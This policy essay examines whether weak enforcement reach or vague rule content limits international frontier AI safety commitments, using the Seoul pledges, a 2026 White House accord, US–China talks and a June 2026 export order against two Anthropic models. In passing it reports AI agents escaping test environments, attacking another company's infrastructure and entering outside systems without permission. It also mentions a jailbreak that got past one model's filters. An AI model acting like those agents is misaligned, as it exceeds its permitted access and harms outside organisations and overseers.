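# Does enforcement reach, more than rule content, limit international commitments on frontier AI safety?

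## What it takes to bind an AI developer in another country

International commitments on frontier AI safety are promises by states or companies about how they will build, test and release the most capable AI systems. They include declarations from summits that began in Britain in 2023, pledges that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty from the same year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives three reasons why researchers want agreements between states on top of national laws: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance takes cooperation; the harms cross borders; and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety. The review also reports a common complaint that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary promises or broad principles.

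One explanation for the weakness of international safety commitments is that they fail mainly because no state can make foreign developers comply, and not because the rules are badly written. A commitment fails when a developer can break it without facing a penalty that would change its conduct. Enforcement reach is a state's practical power to penalize a person or company, wherever they are, for breaking a rule. Rule content is what a rule requires, of whom, and by what measurable standard. If this explanation is right, a state that gained power over foreign developers under an unchanged agreement would alter their behaviour more than a state that improved the agreement's text but gained no power.

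Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in objecting, in a letter to the US Senate, that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Congress can pass a statute that binds the American companies the signatories had in mind, but it has no such simple remedy for a company in Hangzhou.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes frontier AI systems as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A frontier developer is a company or other body that trains models at or near that level. Compute is the computing power used to train or run models. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total FLOP measures the size of a training run. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or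 ten trillion trillion operations, as a class with "systemic risk". An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Once the developer has published them, a state may still punish the developer but cannot recall the copies.

Two kinds of agreement matter most here. A compute agreement caps, licenses or monitors large-scale AI computing. An evaluation agreement requires developers to have their models tested for dangerous capabilities at set points, either by an outside body or in front of one. Both are plausible subjects for diplomacy because *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists oversight of compute providers and evaluation of models among the areas where international rules bring strong benefits.

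Nearly all frontier AI developers are in the United States and China. Any other government that wants to bind them is therefore dealing with foreign companies, and the United States and China are each dealing with the other's national champions.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law distinguishes a state's authority to make rules for people and companies (jurisdiction to prescribe) from its authority to act on those rules through arrests, searches, seizures, inspections or shutdowns (jurisdiction to enforce).

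A state needs some link to the conduct or the person before it can make rules for them. The simplest link is territory, which covers a training run in a local data centre no matter who owns the company. Nationality covers a state's own citizens and companies wherever they work. The effects principle lets a state regulate conduct abroad that does substantial harm at home. The protective principle covers conduct abroad that threatens the state itself, and the textbook example is counterfeiting its currency. A rule is extraterritorial when it applies to conduct or persons outside the territory of the state that made it.

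Such links are easy to find for a technology whose products cross borders in seconds. When the British government was preparing a bill on frontier AI, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, applied the effects principle by proposing that the bill cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. If Parliament enacted this provision, it would apply on paper to a laboratory in California or Zhejiang, but it would not allow British inspectors to enter either one.

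The classic authority for the distinction is the *Lotus* case. In August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas in the Aegean, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France protested that only the state whose flag the ship flew could try him. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In 1927 its judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

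The Court held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it, and this limit on enforcement remains basic law. On prescription, it held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws and the jurisdiction of their courts to persons and acts abroad, unless some rule of international law forbids it. Later treaties reversed the judgment's result for collisions at sea, and lawyers still dispute how far the freedom to prescribe extends. Most governments now cite a positive link, such as the four above.

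Turkey was able to arrest Demons because the *Lotus* sailed on to a Turkish port. If the ship had gone to Marseille instead, Turkey would have had the same legal grounds to prosecute him but no defendant. A state that wants to bind a foreign AI developer similarly has to find something the developer needs that passes through the state's territory, such as chips, customers, dollar payments or travelling staff. Enforcement reach is therefore broader than jurisdiction to enforce, because a government can harm a foreign company abroad by acting entirely within its own territory, for example by forbidding its banks to serve the company.

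Caputo and colleagues saw the limits of the British clause and advised the government not to assert too much power outside its jurisdiction, to rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and to keep direct action for emergencies. They also expected a "London Effect", in which domestic law has some influence on what companies do elsewhere even without enforcement. If that effect turned out to be large, enforcement reach would matter less than claimed.

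### Four conditions

A commitment binds a foreign developer only if the rule is clear enough for people to tell compliance from breach, someone can detect breaches, a penalty can reach the violator, and a government is willing to impose it. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other three hold.

Suppose two countries, Ardenia and Belmark, agree that no company will release a model trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP until an outside laboratory has tested whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen. Kestrel, a company in Belmark, releases such a model without this test.

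- If the agreement had asked only for "appropriate testing", Kestrel could produce the notes from an afternoon of its own trials, and nobody could show a breach.
- With the clear text, Kestrel might split its training run among four data centres and report a quarter of the total. If no outsider can count the FLOP, Ardenia never learns that the rule applied.
- Perhaps the breach is public and Ardenia fines Kestrel five billion dollars. Kestrel has no office, customers, suppliers or bank account in Ardenia, and courts in Belmark, like courts in most countries, do not collect another state's fines.
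- Or Kestrel rents its chips from an Ardenian cloud company, and one order could cut it off by evening. Ardenia's president is negotiating a trade deal with Belmark and does not sign the order.

A little arithmetic, in the manner of the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, shows how the last three interact. Let *G* be what the developer gains by breaking the rule, *p* the chance that someone detects the breach, *q* the chance that a government then acts, and *C* the cost that actually lands on the developer, as opposed to the fine on paper. A developer that looks only at money complies when

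*p* × *q* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by not complying, the landed cost is $10 billion, and the chances of detection and action are 50% each. The expected cost is $2.5 billion, so the developer complies. If the chance of action drops to 10%, the expected cost falls to $0.5 billion, and doubling the penalty raises it only to $1 billion. Reach is *C* in this formula. Increasing it helps a great deal when *p* and *q* are both fairly high, but hardly at all when either is close to zero. The model leaves out companies that comply because of their reputation, customers or staff, so it probably understates compliance.

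Belmark could have punished Kestrel at any time, since a company's home government nearly always has the power to do so. Treaties usually rely on this. Parties to the Council of Europe convention promise to adopt "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures", and each is responsible for its own enforcement. Reach across a border is decisive only when the home government will not act or is itself behind the breach. The claim that reach is the main limit therefore assumes that home governments are often unwilling to act, which makes it harder to separate from the rival claim that the main limit is political will.

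### Rival diagnoses

Many international lawyers would start with the law itself. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, published in Just Security in September, argue that technology leaders' warnings "demand urgent international legal efforts" to regulate AI. Two months later in the same journal, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, had earlier proposed a broad framework convention with specific obligations on issues where states already converge. An American domestic proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), makes the bluntest case for putting standards first. Nuclear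 facilities have hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, but AI has no equivalent. Without such standards, the proposal says, "nothing else works", because regulators cannot set requirements and examiners cannot enforce them.

There is good evidence that the existing texts are poor. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many commitments were too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. Ardenia's lawyers would have had the same trouble with "appropriate testing". But the companies wrote these policies for themselves. A company has little reason to be exact if it expects no penalty, and some reason to be vague if it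 expects one, so the low scores do not show whether loose wording causes weak enforcement or results from it.

Precise rules carry a risk of their own. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes rules that rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the lawmaker cares about, and that stop working when the proxy no longer matches the rule's purpose. Training compute is such a proxy for dangerous capability. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer FLOP to reach a given capability, so a threshold that nobody revises will miss models it was meant to cover.

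The two governments that matter most are already drafting similar provisions, which counts against the law-first view. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* compares a Chinese standards framework with a bipartisan discussion draft in the US House of Representatives and finds both near a reference band of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP for the most advanced systems. It finds the strongest agreement on the principle that developers should test before they deploy. A shared threshold settles which models a rule covers, which is a good part of what a compute agreement needs. An evaluation agreement must also define what counts as passing. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a test's prompts can shift its results, and they cite the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Agreeing on wording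 is therefore a real problem, and it is worse for testing than for compute.

The law-first diagnosis would be stronger if there were a case in which a government had the power and will to enforce a rule against a known offender, but had to back down because nobody could say what the rule required. Evidence that foreign companies had obeyed a precise rule with no penalty attached would support it even more.

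Others think the weak point is verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, concludes that no reliable mechanism exists for independently confirming companies' claims about safety and security, according to the summary that the research library Altiorem published as *Frontier AI auditing*. Compute is more promising. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that large-scale development needs big, physical data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Compute is also "excludable", meaning that a state can withhold it, so cutting off access could serve as a penalty. How much inspectors could see is a matter for the draft treaties. If verification is the main bottleneck, the record should contain breaches that were discovered late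 or by accident, followed by prompt and effective penalties once a government knew. Open breaches with no consequence would count against this view.

McBride and Thierer (2025) offer the remaining, and most pessimistic, rival explanation. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an essay on the legal site Lawfare, they argue that states will cheat when their security or prosperity is under threat, and that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". They add that the United States would be foolish to restrict itself, since rivals would use the pause to catch up or pull ahead. On this view, neither better drafting nor enforcement reach would help, because the governments that have that reach do not want the agreement. They also draw on the other explanations, doubting that countries could agree on what "safe" means and arguing that monitoring would require deep access to models,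 datasets and code, which competitors are very unlikely to grant.

Its most telling evidence is that China refused to sign a non-binding blueprint on military AI. The blueprint carried no penalties, so fear of them cannot explain the refusal. There are similar signs from the United States. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. That report is second-hand and comes from an opinion piece. It is also hard to reconcile with the convergence on thresholds and testing that GCSP describes, although governments can want a rule for their rivals' developers while resisting it for their own.

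Will and reach are the hardest pair to tell apart, because inaction looks the same from outside whether a government could not act or would not. The useful cases are those where a state clearly controlled something a foreign company needed. If the state used that leverage and the company complied, even under a crude or badly drafted rule, the case supports the claim that reach matters more than rule content. If the state never used its leverage, or imposed a penalty and then lifted it in return for a trade concession, a lack of reach does not explain the failure to enforce.

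## The White House accord, the Trump–Xi channel and other promises without penalties

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the first broad international promise about frontier AI. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic harm" and, as Mobile World Live reported, agreed to encourage developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. A promise to encourage developers is hard to break, so even with penalties in place there would have been little to penalize.

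The promises companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were more definite. Longterm Wiki counts 16 original signatories, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that line. In the accountability section of the text, ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise only to maintain "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign people and resources to them, which leaves each company accountable only to itself.

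In December 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Eight signatories were missing from the list: the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, along with IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris deadline and published the final version six months late, for which there was no penalty.

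Twelve out of twenty is a respectable result for a promise with no sanction behind it, and it counts somewhat against the idea that companies act only when a state can punish them. But publishing a document takes little effort, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives low scores, which suggest that many companies met the promise in form but committed to little of substance. Nationality does not separate the companies on METR's list from those missing, since IBM and Inflection are missing and both are American.

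### A month of voluntary testing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Under the order, federal agencies can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before public release. Developers can decline to take part, as Newsday (2026) reported.

An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Trump was about to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's note to clients. He reportedly did so because David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser, had raised concerns. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes the delay to broader industry pushback, including from Sacks. Newsday reported that Trump himself worried such a policy could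 dull America's technological edge.

Officials took the resulting framework to Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reported that the threshold for which models the framework covers is classified. A month later, a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The secrecy matters because a voluntary scheme relies on embarrassment. If a company releases a powerful model without offering it for testing, customers and journalists cannot tell whether the framework covered the model, so they cannot blame the company for skipping the testing. Officials can tell, but the order gives them no way to penalize the company.

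### The accord of 29 September

By September several developers had admitted that their models had escaped during tests. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents had left their testing area and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. On 29 September Trump met industry leaders at the White House, and six companies signed a one-page statement with him. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Later official statements list xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in Seoul, did not sign this statement.

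The statement goes by two names. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the signed document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both report the same signatories, four layers of controls and sentence about future laws, so they refer to one document.

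"Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", though the law firm Arnold & Porter has pointed out that the order does not change the legal definition. Researchers normally use the term only for systems far more capable than any human, but the accord also applies to the frontier models that companies are training and selling now.

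Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits":

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
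- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that repairs happen.

The signatories add that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time" and that they are committed to them either way.

The September text had no dates. The companies supplied some on 3 December, at a meeting with the White House's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out the deadlines:

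| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping the accord |

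The last promise is weaker than the rest. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, whereas they "committed" to having the internal standards. Stan also noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, give it a narrow brief, and still comply fully the following summer without a completed audit.

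The accord sets no consequence for a company that misses a deadline. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no enforcement mechanism in the document, and Trump called it "morally binding". Companies are still subject to other laws. Asked about misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch offenders. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. That agency can sue companies for deceiving the public, and a public safety promise that a company never meant to keep is arguably a deception. Duball also reports a class action against OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face incident. Such a suit would penalize a company for the damage, not for failing to hire an auditor.

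### Why there is no penalty

All six signatories are American companies with their headquarters, executives and most of their money in the United States. Congress could fine them, and courts could seize their assets if they did not pay. A lack of reach over the companies therefore cannot explain why the accord has no penalty.

Loose drafting explains only a little of the problem. "Operating as intended" is a poor standard, since the company decides what it intended, and the text sets no compute threshold or pass mark. It also states no test of who is fit to be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this part of the deal a giant loophole and asked who audits the auditors; Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from an answer. But other promises in the accord are clear. For example, anyone can find out on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. Suppose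 that doing without an auditor saves a company $20 million, and that officials notice 95% of the time and act in half of those cases. A $50 million fine would then carry an expected cost of $23.75 million, so hiring the auditor would be cheaper. Where the wording is weak, lawmakers can improve it. The News International reported that California had passed the first law on audit standards that same month.

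The better explanation is that the people in charge did not want a penalty. Trump said that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sacks argued that existing security laws would already punish negligent companies, but safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the harm is done. Some supporters like the accord partly because it has no penalty. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the path to self-regulation in many ways a positive step. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the outside auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead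 of company leaders, which would have been a modest move towards enforcement.

A president cannot create a fine by signing an accord with six executives. That requires a statute, and Duball describes Congress as being at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the technology had overtaken earlier legislative proposals and that consensus was "elusive". A president who wanted a penalty would therefore have needed votes in Congress or an existing legal power. The administration used such a power in June, when it issued the order that took two Anthropic models offline.

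Foreign competition is harder to dismiss. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", and fear of losing an edge made him hesitate over the 90-day draft. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Enforcement reach may therefore matter indirectly. If Washington cannot bind developers in Beijing or Hangzhou, it may decline to bind its own, and the accord would then lack a penalty partly because the United States cannot enforce its rules abroad.

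That reasoning has some force for rules that slow training, but very little for a rule about hiring auditors, which would cost a company like Google a trivial sum and cause no obvious delay. The companies' own behaviour also weakens it. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September while warning that Chinese firms might eventually pull ahead, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also scaled back his company's development. If the executives with the most to lose from Chinese competition could accept some delay, the government could probably have insisted on an audit. Competition looks more like politicians' justification for their choice than a constraint that forced it.

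### What Trump and Xi agreed

An agreement with China would weaken the competition argument, because American companies would no longer be accepting limits alone. The two governments have begun to talk. In May 2026, as GCSP noted, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Xi Jinping spent three days in Washington in late September, and both sides then announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session scheduled for November. The Chinese statement was a single page and light on detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). At the summit, the leaders also extended their trade truce by two months and, according to the White House, agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence".

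They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The American side added that both leaders wanted humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, remarked that neither government had explained how this would work. The aim goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

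It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention it or the incident channel, although Xi asked for "concrete action" to implement what the leaders had already agreed. Officials may have met quietly, or the dialogue may have been postponed.

The announced terms include nothing that would constrain a developer: no cap on computing power, no duty to test a model and no right of inspection. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after both summits. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named new American curbs on AI chips as one possible strain on the relationship.

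The lack of a penalty matters less for an incident channel than for most promises. If an AI agent built in one country starts attacking computers in the other, both governments gain from a quick explanation, and neither gains much by secretly breaking a promise to answer a call. But neither can force the other to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. In a war, a government has strong reasons to break a promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions, and outsiders would struggle to detect the breach. More reach over developers would not help enforce that promise, because the violator would be the state itself and not a company that a court could fine.

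### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. In a statement on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 suits the subject better than most forums because the United States and China are both members.

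So far this is only a list of topics, and the American government has been hostile to international commitments of this kind. Its delegation went to the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 to argue for "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The softer tone of the Trump–Xi meetings may mean that Washington objects less to talking with Beijing than to being bound by a large group, though two summits are limited evidence.

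Britain could bind at least one frontier developer without waiting for the G20. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come first. Like the United States, Britain has chosen to begin with a promise despite having power over a developer on its own soil.

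## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, before settling for a voluntary accord in September, the administration forced Anthropic, an American company, to withdraw two models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with filters that block hacking tasks. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

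Within three days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a "jailbreak", a prompting method that got past some of Fable 5's filters. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and a 24-hour scramble followed. According to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, former White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding.

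At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that night and left its older models running.

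Company staff then met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter in Anthropic's support. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 came back first despite its weaker safeguards, presumably because officials could vet a short list of users but not the public.

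On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. It also promised officials earlier access to future models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research.

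### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order applied to "foreign persons," a category based on nationality and immigration status, but website operators mostly see users' locations. Location doesn't distinguish a French researcher on a temporary visa in Boston from an American in the next office. "Foreign person" also covers companies incorporated abroad. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

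An approximate check would have been legally risky for Anthropic. If, for example, 50 million foreigners used Fable 5 and a hastily built filter caught 99% of them, half a million would still get through, and prosecutors could treat each one as an unlicensed export. Switching the models off for everyone was the only quick way to be sure of complying. With a few months' notice, Anthropic could perhaps have asked customers for identity documents, as banks do, and kept the models running for Americans.

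The order also shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

### How an is-informed letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which civilian goods and technologies need a licence to leave the United States. It normally does so through published regulations, but it can also send a company an is-informed letter, a private notice that a named activity now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, without public consultation. In practice such a letter is close to a ban. The company can apply for a licence, but according to BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, officials start from a presumption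 of refusal under the regulation that Lutnick used.

Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and broader public rules have often followed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explained this history and called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. The letter was still secret then, so people could only guess at its legal basis. Just Security mentioned as a possible basis a power concerning weapons of mass destruction, which Commerce had used for the chip letters.

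Once Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, lawyers could see that Lutnick had used something else. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, sets out the two grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
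- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows BIS to demand a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up in military-intelligence use in certain countries.

The military-intelligence regulation names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and covers a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Lutnick applied it to users in Canada and Norway. Commerce could argue that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily pose as a Norwegian, and the regulation mentions diversion. But the regulation defines military-intelligence use narrowly, as work on listed military items in support of an armed service's intelligence arm. Lutnick did not say which work of this kind the models made possible.

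The emerging-technology power has a procedural problem because it applies to technologies that the government has identified under an earlier part of the same section. The official text calls for an interagency process led by the president (GovInfo, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*), which must include a public comment period (FindLaw's copy). On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed this process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

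In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. According to S&P Global (2026), he reasoned that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. That fairly describes how the letters usually work, but it does not explain how the models came to count as an identified emerging technology, which the four members of Congress had asked.

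### Is a prompt an export?

American law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. For example, if a company in San Francisco shows a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer on a work visa, this counts as an export to India. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalized citizens.

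Giving a foreign employee a copy of a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, probably counts as a release. A customer sends prompts to a model that runs on Anthropic's side and gets answers back, but never receives the weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that calling this a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that merely potential access is not one, because neither reveals the underlying technology.

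BIS has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remain on the bureau's website and that industry relies on. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. The bill suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power, although legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already claims.

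The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. If enough access lets a rival copy a model's abilities, access starts to resemble a transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay's counterargument is a comparison with ordinary software. The text of the BIS regulation expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. This is a good reading of the rule, but it is less reassuring in practice, because Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek use distillation to extract its models' abilities.

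Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that an answer containing working attack code might itself be an export, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items. On this theory, it would not matter whether anyone had released the model, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the theory would support a control only on certain answers. To justify a total ban this way, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep such answers from foreign users, which was in dispute. Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone build.

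Other laws fit no better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency-powers statute that authorizes them exempts "informational materials", and Treasury has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter. Commerce might have put model weights on its published control list, but the Trump administration had dropped the Biden-era rule that would have created the entry.

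On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington to overturn the order. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarized the complaint as arguing that Commerce had exceeded both the export control statute and the emergency-powers statute. Legion dropped the case after access returned, so no judge ruled on its claims. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the real issue was "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". Commerce can still send such a letter, and the next company to receive one will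 face the same uncertainty.

### The government's reason and the missing standard

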